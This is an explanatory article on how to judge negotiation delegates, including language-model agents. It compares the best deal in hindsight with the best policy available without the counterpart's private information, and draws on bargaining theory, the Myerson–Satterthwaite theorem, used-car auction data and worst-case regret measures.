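# Judging negotiation delegates: the best possible deal in hindsight versus the best policy without it

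## What are the two benchmarks?

A negotiation delegate is a person or AI system that bargains with another party (the counterpart) on behalf of a person or organisation (the principal). Lawyers, estate agents and purchasing managers have long done this work, and software built on large language models has begun to do it too. The principal's judgment of how well the delegate did depends on what the principal compares the result with.

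A delegate's result can be compared with the hindsight optimum, which is the best deal the principal could have had given what the counterpart privately knew. It can also be compared with the ex-ante optimum, which is the best result any delegate could have expected to reach without that knowledge. On average, the hindsight optimum is at least as high as the ex-ante optimum, and in the simple example below it is twice as high. Even the best possible delegate may therefore look poor when compared with the hindsight optimum.

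### Limits, bargaining range and surplus

Each party to a negotiation has a limit, the worst price it would still accept, which economists call the reservation price. Negotiators normally keep it to themselves. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use the standard model to test language models as bargainers. A buyer with limit b and a seller with limit s negotiate over one item. If b is at least as high as s, any price from s to b leaves both sides at least as well off as walking away. This interval is called the bargaining range, or the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA).

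A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with its limit. At a price of p, the buyer's surplus is b − p and the seller's is p − s. These add up to b − s at any price, so once a deal is certain, every further dollar for the principal comes out of the counterpart's share. Without a deal, both sides get zero. When b is below s, no price suits both parties and the correct outcome is no deal, so a failed negotiation does not by itself show that the delegate did badly. Neither party knows beforehand whether b is below s. A deal beyond a party's limit is worse for it than no deal, and Bergemann and colleagues assign such a deal a value of minus infinity.

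The delegate follows a policy, a rule that determines what it does in every situation it can observe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, define a policy as a map from information states to actions. An information state holds the history of offers and messages, the delegate's private knowledge (its principal's limit, for instance) and its beliefs about the counterpart. It does not include the counterpart's actual limit, which the delegate has to guess. In their test environment, TERMS-Bench, the counterpart is a simulator, so the evaluator can look up that limit. The evaluator can therefore work out both benchmarks and has to decide which one to hold the delegate to.

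### One offer for a bicycle

Suppose a principal wants a used bicycle and will pay up to $100. The seller has a secret minimum price, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The delegate knows these odds but not the minimum. The delegate makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, an assumption that keeps the arithmetic short. The seller accepts any offer that reaches the minimum, and otherwise the talks end.

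An offer of p dollars succeeds if the seller's minimum is p or less, which happens with probability p/100. If it succeeds, the principal gains 100 − p dollars. The average gain is therefore (100 − p) × p/100.

| Offer | Chance of a deal | Gain if the seller accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | $80 | $16 |
| $40 | 40% | $60 | $24 |
| $50 | 50% | $50 | $25 |
| $60 | 60% | $40 | $24 |
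| $80 | 80% | $20 | $16 |

A higher offer succeeds more often but earns less when it does. The factors p and 100 − p add up to 100, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The best offer is therefore $50, which earns $25 on average.

A buyer who knew the seller's minimum would do much better by offering exactly that amount. The seller would always accept, and the principal would gain 100 − s. Since the average minimum is $50, the average gain is $50.

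Half of the missing $25 comes from overpaying sellers and half from losing deals. Half of all sellers have a minimum below $50 and accept the offer. Their average minimum is $25, so the delegate overpays them by $25 on average. The other half refuse. Their average minimum is $75, so with each refusal the principal loses a deal worth $25 on average. Each loss occurs half the time, so each lowers the average result by $12.50. The delegate can reduce the loss from refusals by offering more, but then it pays more to sellers who would have taken less. An offer of $50 minimizes the sum of the two losses.

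### Splitting the distance to hindsight

The same reasoning applies to any negotiation in which the odds are known. Let s be the counterpart's private information (for the bicycle, the seller's minimum), and let u(π, s) be the principal's average gain when a delegate with policy π meets a counterpart with that information. E is the average over all possible values of s.

- The hindsight optimum H(s) is the best result for the principal against a counterpart with information s. For the bicycle H(s) = 100 − s, and its average E[H(s)] is 50. In longer negotiations "best result" can mean several things, but with a single offer there is no ambiguity.
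- The ex-ante optimum V\* is the highest value of E[u(π, s)] that any policy can reach using only the delegate's information. For the bicycle it is 25.
- The delegate's own policy earns V(π) = E[u(π, s)].

The average distance between the delegate and hindsight then splits into two parts:

E[H(s)] − V(π) = (E[H(s)] − V\*) + (V\* − V(π))

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the information gap, which no delegate with the same information can close. The second is the policy shortfall, the amount the principal loses because the delegate's policy is not the best one.

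A delegate that always offers $60 earns $24 on average, $26 less than the hindsight benchmark of $50. Of that difference, $25 is information gap (50 − 25) and $1 is policy shortfall (25 − 24). An evaluator could correctly report that the delegate secured either 48% of the best possible result (24/50) or 96% (24/25). Only the second percentage indicates how much a better delegate could have added.

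The identity simply adds and subtracts V\*, but it is useful because π does not appear in the first bracket. If two delegates have the same information and face the same odds, the information gap adds the same amount to each one's distance from hindsight. On average, the two benchmarks therefore rank such delegates in the same order, and an evaluator who only wants to know which is better can use either. The choice matters when the evaluator wants to know how good a delegate is, compares delegates that faced different counterparts, or has only a few deals to go on. All of this assumes that someone knows the odds. When nobody does, theorists use other measures, such as worst-case regret and the competitive ratio.

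### The expected value of perfect information

The information gap has an older name in decision analysis, the applied study of choice under uncertainty. There it is called the expected value of perfect information, meaning the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. Boncompte Pons (2018), in *The expected value of perfect information in unrepeatable decision-making*, credits the definition to a 1967 article by Szaniawski, but the term is already the heading of a part of Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000), first published in 1961.

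Boncompte Pons also gives a short proof that the alternative with the highest expected payoff has the lowest average opportunity cost, and that this cost equals the expected value of perfect information. An alternative's opportunity cost in a given state of the world is the best payoff available in that state minus the alternative's own payoff. Averaged over the states, the best payoffs contribute the same amount for every alternative, so only the alternative's expected payoff makes a difference. The proof covers problems with finitely many states, but the same steps work for the bicycle, where the minimum can be any amount up to $100, and they show that no offer can bring the average shortfall from the best deal in hindsight below $25.

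In the standard textbook case, a company owns land with a one-in-four chance of oil. Drilling earns $700,000 if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there is none, while selling the land earns $90,000 either way. Without further information, the company should drill, for an expected payoff of $100,000. With perfect information, it would drill only if there was oil and sell otherwise, for an expected payoff of $242,500. The information is worth the difference, $142,500.

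Boncompte Pons finds $142,500 unacceptable as a price for a survey, because no sensible manager would pay more than the $100,000 it costs to drill and find out. That comparison omits the $90,000 the company could have had by selling. A company that drills a dry hole loses both amounts, so a survey that warned it would save $190,000. The hole is dry three times in four, so the average saving is $142,500.

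A second complaint in the same paper is stronger. The expected value of drilling is $100,000, yet no single well brings in that amount. An expected value describes a long run of similar decisions, but many decisions are made only once. The bicycle's $25 is the same kind of average. To a delegate that would otherwise offer $50, the seller's secret is worth nothing if the minimum is exactly $50, because that was already the best possible offer. If the minimum is one cent higher, the secret is worth almost $50, because without it the seller would refuse the offer and the delegate would lose the deal.

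### What a single deal can hide

Suppose the seller's minimum is $55. The delegate with the best policy offers $50 and fails to buy the bicycle, while the delegate that offers $60 buys it and gains $40. The best possible deal in hindsight was to buy at $55 and gain $45, so by that standard the better policy falls short by $45 and the worse one by only $5. A principal who saw only this deal would dismiss the delegate with the better policy.

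In half of all cases the minimum is $50 or less, so offers of $50 and $60 both succeed, but the $60 offer pays $10 more. In one case in ten the minimum lies between $50 and $60, and only the $60 offer succeeds, gaining $40. In the remaining four cases in ten both fail. Averaged over all cases, the $60 offer loses $5 by overpaying and gains $4 from the extra deals, so its policy shortfall is $1. The many small overpayments are harder to notice than the occasional extra deals.

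This one deal is no more informative when compared with the ex-ante optimum. An evaluator who compared the $40 gain with the $25 benchmark would wrongly conclude that the delegate who offered $60 had beaten the best possible policy by $15. The $25 is that policy's average gain over all sellers. The evaluator has to judge the $60 offer, which the delegate made without knowing the minimum.

### Ex ante, interim and ex post

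Economists distinguish three stages at which one can judge a decision under uncertainty. Ex ante, nobody has any private information yet. At the interim stage, each party knows its own private information but not the other's. Ex post, both parties know everything. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which one evaluates people's welfare and in whether one takes into account that people may have reasons to misreport what they know.

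All three stages can matter within one purchase. Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016) set three conditions for a trading procedure between a buyer and a seller with private values. The ex post condition is that they trade for every pair of values in which the buyer's is at least the seller's. The ex ante condition is that the procedure does not lose money on average. The interim condition is that each party, once it knows its own value, expects not to lose. This last condition can fail in schemes that otherwise work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey written for that year's economics prize, describes a method of funding public projects that produces fully efficient outcomes. The method works only if participation is compulsory, because some people would prefer to stay out after learning how much the project is worth to them.

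Under this classification, the bicycle delegate is at the interim stage, because it knows that its principal will pay up to $100 but doesn't know the seller's minimum. In "ex-ante optimum", "ex ante" means only "before the counterpart's information is known". The difference doesn't matter for a delegate that serves one principal, because a policy can make the offer depend on the principal's limit, and the best policy across all limits is the one that is best for each limit. With these odds, that policy is to offer half the limit. If the principal will pay only $80, the delegate should offer $40, which earns $16 on average, compared with $32 in hindsight. If the seller's minimum turns out to be $90, no deal was possible, so the delegate has missed nothing.

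Efficiency also differs from both benchmarks because it measures the gains of both sides, while the benchmarks count only what the principal gets. A delegate that always offered $100 would buy the bicycle every time and so lose none of the available surplus, but it would do very badly by either benchmark because all of that surplus would go to the seller.

Another result from that literature does not apply to delegates. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes that an outcome that is efficient ex ante is also efficient ex post in every state of the world. This result concerns outcomes that can vary freely with the true state, whether or not the people involved would reveal it. The delegate has to make the same offer to every seller, so the best ex-ante policy can still miss a good deal. If the seller's minimum is $55, the $50 offer fails, although any price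 between $55 and $100 would have made both sides better off.

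## How far below the best deal in hindsight does a perfect delegate fall?

In the bicycle case, the best possible delegate gains $25 on average, half of the $50 it would gain with hindsight. That share would be different with other sellers. A delegate that can estimate the seller's minimum to within a few dollars loses almost nothing by not knowing it exactly, but if minimums vary widely, it can lose most of what it would gain with hindsight.

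In the table below, the principal would still pay up to $100 and the seller's minimum still averages $50, so the hindsight optimum averages $50 in every row. The rows differ only in the range of possible minimums, and every amount within each range is equally likely.

| Seller's minimum lies between | Best offer | Chance of a deal | Ex-ante optimum | Share of hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
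| $49 and $51 | $51 | 100% | $49.00 | 98% |
| $40 and $60 | $60 | 100% | $40.00 | 80% |
| $25 and $75 | $62.50 | 75% | $28.13 | 56% |
| $0 and $100 | $50 | 50% | $25.00 | 50% |

When the range is narrow, the delegate should offer the top of it. It then never loses a deal, and the information gap is all overpayment. When the range is wider than about $33, the delegate does better to offer less than the top and lose the deals with the most expensive sellers.

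The delegate's share depends on the shape of the distribution as well as its width. If the seller's minimum is the higher of two random draws between $0 and $100, fewer sellers would accept a low price, so the best offer rises to $66.67 and the delegate's share falls to 44%. The share can fall much further if a few sellers would accept far less than the rest.

### When every offer earns a dollar

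Let w = 100 − s be the available surplus, which the principal would gain by paying exactly the seller's minimum. Suppose w ranges from $1 to $100, and the chance that it is at least x dollars is 1/x. Every seller leaves at least $1 of surplus, half leave at least $2, and one in a hundred would give the bicycle away.

A delegate that wants to keep x dollars for its principal offers 100 − x dollars. The seller accepts with probability 1/x, so the average gain is x × 1/x, or $1. An offer of $99 earns a certain $1, an offer of $50 earns $50 one time in fifty, and an offer of $0 earns $100 one time in a hundred. Every offer from $0 to $99 has the same average gain, so the ex-ante optimum is $1.

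With hindsight, the principal would gain the whole of w. The average of w is the sum of the chances that it reaches each level:

E[w] = ∫₀¹ 1 dx + ∫₁¹⁰⁰ (1/x) dx = 1 + ln 100 ≈ 5.61

A perfect delegate therefore secures $1 out of $5.61, or about 18%.

If the surplus can run up to M dollars instead of $100, the hindsight optimum becomes 1 + ln M, while the ex-ante optimum stays at $1. Each tenfold increase in M adds ln 10, about $2.30, to the hindsight optimum, because a buyer with hindsight can fit the offer to each seller. A delegate that makes every seller the same offer gains nothing from the wider range, because asking for more loses exactly as much in refused offers as it gains from the sellers who accept. Its share of the hindsight optimum is 1/(1 + ln M), which falls slowly towards zero as M grows. The share is still 6.7% when the surplus can reach $1 million, and it drops to 1% only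 when M is about 10⁴³.

No other distribution of surplus between $1 and $100 gives a perfect delegate a smaller share of the hindsight optimum. If the best offer earns V on average, the chance that the surplus reaches x is at most V/x, since otherwise a delegate that tried to keep x would earn more than V on average. Adding up these chances shows that the hindsight optimum is at most V × (1 + ln(100/V)). The delegate can always keep $1, so V is at least 1 and the share is at least 1/(1 + ln 100), the same 18%. An evaluator who knows only that a delegate got 18% of the hindsight optimum therefore cannot tell whether it negotiated badly or perfectly.

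### Secrets on both sides

So far only the seller has had a secret. In most negotiations the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit either, so even two perfect negotiators miss some deals that would have benefited both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer and one seller who bargain over one item. They assume that:

- each party knows its own limit and regards the other's as an independent random draw from an interval on which every value is possible;
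- the two intervals overlap, so that a deal may or may not be worthwhile;
- both parties are risk neutral, and each takes part only if it expects not to lose by it;
- no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's and never when it is below.

The theorem covers any bargaining rules because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a referee could ask each party for its limit in confidence, work out what that party would have done in the game, and impose the result. If a party could gain by lying to the referee, its original strategy would not have been its best one. So it is enough to study procedures in which both sides report their limits honestly.

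The bicycle example shows why such a procedure runs out of money. Suppose the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the parties trade whenever the buyer's limit is higher. A buyer with limit b then trades with probability b/100. A buyer whose limit is one dollar higher could report b, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain an extra dollar from each trade. To keep this buyer honest, the procedure must therefore give it an expected gain at least b/100 dollars larger than that of a buyer with limit b. Adding up these increases from a limit of zero gives a buyer with limit b an expected gain of at least b²/200 dollars, which averages $16.67 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain at least $16.67 on average. Together the two sides need $33.33, but trade creates only $16.67 on average. An outsider would have to supply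 the other $16.67, which is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate (1/6 when limits run from 0 to 1).

The result can fail without its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with a seller whose limit is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose limit is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that neither party can credibly prove its limit, an assumption spelled out in lecture notes from Ohio State University. The notes also include a case in which each party starts with half of the item. Neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so neither knows whether to overstate or understate its value, and a simple rule achieves full efficiency.

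### What the best procedure achieves

Economists call the total surplus from making every worthwhile trade the first-best gains. The second-best gains are the most that any procedure can achieve when both sides have secrets, take part voluntarily and receive no subsidy. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a procedure can run without a subsidy only if the buyer's and seller's limits differ by at least $50 on average in the deals that go through. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average difference would be only $33.33. The procedure therefore has to exclude the deals with the least to gain, and excluding all those with a difference below $25 raises the average to exactly $50.

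Trade then happens in 9/32 of all pairings instead of half. The average gain per pairing is 9/32 × $50, or $14.06, so the best procedure achieves 84% of the first-best gain of $16.67. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two gains are 9/64 and 1/6. The procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the gains, because each lost deal was worth less than $25.

A simple game analysed in Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) reaches this maximum. Buyer and seller each submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with minimum s asks for 2s/3 + $25 and a buyer with limit b bids 2b/3 + $8.33, so they trade exactly when b exceeds s by at least $25. The game has many other equilibria, some much less efficient, but in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*,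 the subjects' behaviour resembled this equilibrium and they captured a large part of the gains.

The sealed-bid game also changes what a perfect delegate can expect. If the principal's limit is $100, the delegate bids $75, buys from every seller whose minimum is $75 or less, and gains $28.13 on average. With a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could gain only $25 on average. In the sealed-bid game, the seller has to name a price before seeing the bid, and sellers with lower minimums ask for less, so the delegate pays them less. The ex-ante optimum depends on both the rules of the negotiation and the delegate's information, so an evaluator has to specify both.

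### At least half of the gains

The 84% applies only to uniform limits. For decades nobody knew how low the figure could go with other distributions. One simple procedure tosses a coin to decide which party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The best procedure does at least as well, so any guarantee for the coin toss also holds for the second-best gains. *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades* (Liu, Ren and Wang, 2023) still described the exact ratio for the coin toss as a well-known open problem.

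Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang showed in 2022 that the coin toss always secures at least 1/8.23 of the first-best gains, or 12%. Fei (2022), in *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*, raised this to 1/3.15, or 32%. Economists also knew of distributions for which no procedure achieves more than 2/e, or 74%. Earlier, McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, had proved a guarantee of one half for cases where the seller's median limit is below the buyer's.

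Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, for any independent, nonnegative limits with finite first-best gains, the best procedure secures at least half of those gains. No higher guarantee is possible, because they also construct distributions for which the best procedure's share is arbitrarily close to one half. A better analysis of the coin toss could not have proved this guarantee, because the coin toss secures less than 44% in some cases.

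Their proof sets a price on each dollar by which a procedure exceeds its budget. By a standard duality argument, it is enough to find, for every such price, a pattern of trades whose gains, after charging for any deficit and crediting any surplus, are at least half of the first best. They build this pattern one buyer limit at a time, starting from the lowest. At each step they copy the trades for the previous limit and, if the required inequality fails, add trades with the cheapest sellers until it holds. Each trade with a low-limit buyer increases what higher-limit buyers must receive to stay honest, which makes the later inequalities harder to satisfy. To prove that the construction always succeeds, they take the shortest case in which it would fail and derive an even shorter one, which is a contradiction.

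*Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (Bergemann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different proof that also covers markets with many buyers, sellers and items. The proof adjusts each party's limit for the payments needed to keep that party honest, then recovers the true limit as an average of adjusted limits along a random walk that stops at a random time. Pairing a long walk on one side with a short one on the other gives a bound of one half, whereas the bound can be arbitrarily weak if the buyer's and seller's walks stop independently.

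### The total and the principal's share

The guarantee of one half concerns the total gain of both sides, not the principal's share, so it is consistent with the harsh case, where the delegate's share tends to zero. In that case an offer of $99 always succeeds, so it achieves the full first-best gain of $5.61, of which the principal gets $1 and the seller $4.61. An offer of nothing also earns the principal $1 on average, but it loses 99 deals in 100 and leaves the seller with no gain. The delegate therefore has no reason to prefer either offer, although the first produces more than five times as much in total.

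The two measures also diverge when both limits are uniform:

| Procedure | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total | Share of first-best gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer makes one offer | $8.33 | $4.17 | $12.50 | 75% |
| Seller makes one offer | $4.17 | $8.33 | $12.50 | 75% |
| Sealed bids, linear equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 | 84% |

A buyer who knew the seller's minimum would offer exactly that and keep the whole $16.67. A buyer's delegate in the sealed-bid game therefore earns only 42% of its hindsight optimum, even though the procedure is the most efficient possible. Averaged over all buyers, the delegate would earn more if it made the only offer, but the seller would earn less and the two sides' combined gain would be lower.

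Fei also notes that when one party makes the only offer, the total gain can fall towards zero as a share of the first best for distributions like the harsh one. Thin tails prevent this. Fei proved that a seller's offer secures at least 58% of the first-best gains if the buyer's limit has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that the chance that the limit lies just above x, given that it is at least x, never falls as x rises.

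### Used cars

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) estimates these quantities for an actual market, using data on about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller sets a secret reserve price before the auction. If the highest bid is below it, the highest bidder can negotiate with the seller by phone, with the auction price as the opening offer.

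Nobody observes the parties' limits directly. Larsen inferred the buyers' limits from the auction prices and bounded the sellers' limits using their first responses. A seller who accepts a price has a limit no higher than that price, and one who walks away has a limit no lower. The results are therefore ranges, and they rest on assumptions, including that the limits are independent after accounting for the car's characteristics.

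For cars sold by dealers, the estimates per negotiation are:

| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade happens | – | – | $2,442–5,045 |
| Best feasible procedure for the total | $553–701 | $1,844–4,328 | $2,397–5,029 |
| Buyer makes one offer | $1,416–3,962 | $360–370 | $1,776–4,332 |
| Seller makes one offer | $474–649 | $1,870–4,349 | $2,344–4,999 |
| Actual bargaining | $822–845 | $1,171–3,088 | $1,993–3,933 |

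Private information alone causes very little loss here. The best feasible procedure falls $9 to $59 short of the first best, which is less than 3%, compared with 16% in the uniform case. The loss is small because the buyer's and seller's limits overlap so little. The buyer has already outbid everyone else, and in 82% to 87% of negotiations the buyer values the car more than the seller does. The best procedure would lose only a few worthwhile deals, and those have little value.

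Actual bargaining does worse, losing 17% to 23% of the first-best gains for dealers' cars and 12% to 20% for cars sold by banks, rental companies and other large fleet owners. About 35% of the negotiations over dealers' cars fail, and in roughly half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. Information constraints like those Myerson and Satterthwaite identified explain almost none of this loss, but the negotiators may not be at fault. Larsen points out that alternating offers may be an inefficient procedure even when both sides play well, that the parties may have settled into one of its worse equilibria, and that the best feasible procedure may be impractical because everyone would need to know the distribution of limits.

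For a delegate who serves only one side, missing information costs far more than $59. A buyer who could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would gain 58% to 79% of the first-best total, comparing the low ends of the two ranges with each other and the high ends with each other. A seller in the same position would gain 77% to 86%. A perfect delegate with that power would therefore fall 14% to 42% short of hindsight, even though private information need reduce the total very little in this market. A buyer's delegate also would not want the procedure that maximises the total, because buyers would gain $553 to $701 per negotiation under it, compared with the $822 to $845 they actually gain.

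## What do regret and competitive ratio measure when the odds are unknown?

The bicycle delegate can work out that $50 is the best offer only because it knows the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Without odds, there is no average gain to maximise, so there is no ex-ante optimum. Larsen could estimate the odds for used cars from about 265,000 attempted sales, but a delegate that buys something unusual or enters a new market has no such record. It may know only the range of possible minimums.

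A delegate that doesn't know the odds can still compare policies by their worst cases. For the bicycle, comparing guaranteed gains hardly narrows the choice, since the seller's minimum may be $100 and every offer up to $100 therefore guarantees a gain of exactly zero. Theorists therefore usually compare a policy's gain with the hindsight optimum. Regret is the optimum minus the gain. The competitive ratio is the share of the optimum that the policy secures in the case where that share is smallest.

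### The smallest worst regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret. Suppose the bicycle delegate offers p dollars. If the seller would have accepted $0, the delegate overpays by p dollars. If the seller's minimum is just above p, the delegate misses a deal worth almost 100 − p dollars. The worst regret against the hindsight optimum is the larger of these two amounts, so the best fixed offer under this rule is $50, with a worst regret of $50.

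A delegate that picks its offer at random can do better, because no single kind of seller is the worst case for every offer it might make. *Robust Revenue Maximization Under Minimal Statistical Information* (2019) illustrates this with a seller who faces one of two markets. In the first, every buyer would pay up to 1. In the second, half would pay up to 2 and half would pay nothing. A price of 1 earns 1/2 per buyer in the second market, and a price of 2 earns nothing in the first. A seller who charges 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 per buyer on average in either market.

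Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, solved the general problem for a seller who knows only the range of what a buyer might pay, and Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short derivation. The bicycle is the mirror image. Let w again be the available surplus and x the amount the delegate tries to keep by offering 100 − x. The delegate draws x at random from the range between 100/e, or $36.79, and $100, with density 1/x. These probabilities add up to ln 100 − ln(100/e) = 1, and the offers run from $0 to $63.21. A seller accepts whenever x is at most w, so against a seller with w of at least $36.79 the delegate gains on average

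∫ x · (1/x) dx, taken from 100/e to w, which equals w − 100/e.

The regret is therefore $36.79 against every seller with a minimum of $63.21 or less. Sellers with higher minimums never accept, but the regret against them is smaller because a deal would have yielded less than $36.79 of surplus. Bergemann and Schlag find the same pattern for a seller, who prices out buyers with low values, and losing those sales cannot cause much regret.

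No policy has a smaller worst-case regret. Suppose the surplus ranges from $36.79 to $100, and the chance that it is at least x is 36.79/x. This is the harsh distribution under which every offer earned an average of a dollar, but with a higher minimum surplus. No offer earns more than $36.79 on average, while the hindsight optimum averages 36.79 × (1 + ln e), or $73.58. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least $36.79, and its worst regret must be at least as high. A delegate that knew these odds exactly would do no better, so the regret here is due entirely to the information gap rather than any fault of the delegate.

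The $36.79 is an average over the delegate's random draws. In a single deal, the delegate may offer $0 to a seller who wanted $1 and miss a gain of $99. A principal who sees only that offer cannot tell whether the delegate followed the minimax-regret policy or made a mistake. The protection can also reduce earnings. If all minimums turn out to be equally likely, the randomised policy earns $19.98 on average, about $5 less than an offer of $50.

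### Guaranteeing a share

The competitive ratio comes from the study of online algorithms, which must handle each request before the next one arrives. For example, a computer has to choose which data to keep in fast memory before it receives a program's later requests. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have compared the performance of such algorithms with the best result possible if the whole sequence of requests were known in advance. Economists have adopted the measure for buyers and sellers who do not know the odds.

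Suppose the delegate knows that the available surplus is between $10 and $100. If it always tries to keep $10, every seller accepts, and in the worst case it gets $10 out of a possible $100, or 10%. A fixed attempt to keep more than $10 guarantees nothing, because some sellers would refuse. With randomisation the guarantee rises to 1/(1 + ln 10), or 30%. Call this number ρ. The delegate tries to keep exactly $10 with probability ρ, and otherwise draws x between $10 and $100 with density ρ/x. Against a seller with surplus w it gains on average

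10ρ + ρ(w − 10) = ρw.

It therefore gets the same 30% from every seller. No policy can guarantee more, because even a perfect delegate gets only 30% under the harsh distribution between $10 and $100.

Hartline compares the policies that different worst-case criteria select. Converted to this example, with a column for what each would earn if all surpluses from $10 to $100 were equally likely, the results are:

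| Policy | Lowest average gain | Lowest share of hindsight | Largest regret | Average gain under equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to keep $10 (highest guaranteed gain) | $10.00 | 10% | $90.00 | $10.00 |
| Randomise for the best guaranteed share | $3.03 | 30% | $69.72 | $16.65 |
| Randomise for the smallest worst regret | $0 | 0% | $36.79 | $22.20 |
| Always try to keep $50 (best policy under equal odds) | $0 | 0% | $50.00 | $27.78 |

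A delegate can be best in one column and worst or nearly worst in another. A poor worst case is a fault only if the principal wanted protection against it. If the principal asked for the highest average under known odds, an evaluator who scores delegates by their lowest share would give 0% to the policy that served the principal best.

The choice between dollars and shares also depends on scale. Minimising the worst regret protects mainly against losing out when the surplus is large, and for an item worth $10,000 the smallest worst regret is $3,679. Hartline prefers the ratio when one rule has to work for both small and large deals. But the ratio needs a lower bound on the surplus. If the surplus may be as low as $1, the best guarantee falls to 18% of the surplus, and if it may be as low as one cent, to 10%. In the original bicycle example, the surplus can be arbitrarily close to zero, so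 no policy can guarantee a positive share, although the regret guarantee of $36.79 still holds.

Competition between sellers raises the guarantee. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2023) studies a seller who knows only the range of what buyers might pay. When the top of the range is ten times the bottom, the seller can guarantee 30% with one buyer and 40% with two. When the top is twice the bottom, the guarantees are 59% and 75%. A delegate that can make two sellers compete is in the same position with the roles reversed.

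Flexible quantities help even more. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) considers a buyer who can purchase any amount and pays the supplier a fixed fraction of what that amount is worth to the buyer. A high-cost supplier then delivers less instead of refusing the deal. If the supplier's cost per unit is constant and the buyer's demand has an elasticity of 2 (a 1% higher price reduces the quantity demanded by about 2%), the buyer should pay half of the value. This secures half of the available surplus at any cost level, so the buyer doesn't need bounds on the supplier's cost. At other elasticities, the guaranteed share is between 1/e (about 37%) and 1, and it is lower when demand is more elastic.

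Eren and Maglaras (2008) argue in *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information* that a relative measure separates "bad market conditions" from "bad decisions", but it does so only in part. Dividing by the hindsight optimum adjusts for how much there was to gain, so a delegate that gets $3 of a possible $10 from a seller scores the same as one that gets $30 of a possible $100. It does not adjust for what the delegate could not know.

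The share also depends on where the evaluator sets zero. A delegate that gains $30 out of a possible $100 has a share of 30%. If the evaluator also counts the $100 that the principal had at the start, the share rises to 130/200, or 65%, but the regret is still $70. Hartline answers this objection by arguing that trade has a natural zero, the absence of a deal. For a delegate, this means measuring gains from the principal's limit.

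With a single counterpart, the two main benchmarks give the same guarantees. Anunrojwong and colleagues compare the seller with one who knows each buyer's value, while Hartline compares it with the best policy for the true odds, an ex-ante optimum. The guarantees match for one buyer because the worst case can always be a market in which every potential buyer has the same value. Anyone who knows the odds in such a market also knows the value, so the two benchmarks are equal. This reasoning fails with two buyers. If both have the same value, an ordinary auction makes them bid each other up to it, so the hard cases are markets in which values vary. The guarantees of 40% and 75% therefore apply to the comparison with a seller who knows each buyer's value, and they could be higher against the best policy for the true odds. The benchmarks also give different results when an evaluator averages over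 a real market with varied sellers.

### Learning from many deals

A delegate that makes many similar deals can learn the odds. Suppose it buys one bicycle a week, each time from a new seller whose minimum price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and it doesn't know these odds at the start. Compared with the best deal available each week, its average regret is at least $25 per purchase, or $1,300 over a year. Even a delegate that knew the odds from the first day would have this much regret. Regret against the best deal each time therefore grows in proportion to the number of deals, however well the delegate learns.

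Learning theorists therefore mostly use another benchmark, the best single price in hindsight. At the end of the year, the evaluator finds the one offer that would have earned the most if made to all 52 sellers. Kleinberg and Leighton introduced this kind of comparison to posted-price selling in 2003. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* note, they compared a seller who adjusts the price from buyer to buyer with one who knows how much the buyers will pay and fixes a single price in advance.

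In this comparison a learner can make its regret per deal negligible. It tries different offers, counts how often sellers accept each one, and moves towards those that earn most. An offer of $45 earns only 25 cents less on average than an offer of $50, so small errors lose little money. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) summarises Kleinberg and Leighton's results for T buyers with stable odds. No algorithm can keep the total regret below the order of √T in general, but under some conditions on demand one algorithm comes within a small factor of that rate. At that rate, the total regret after 10,000 deals is on the order of 100 deals' worth of gain, or about 1% per deal, apart from constant factors.

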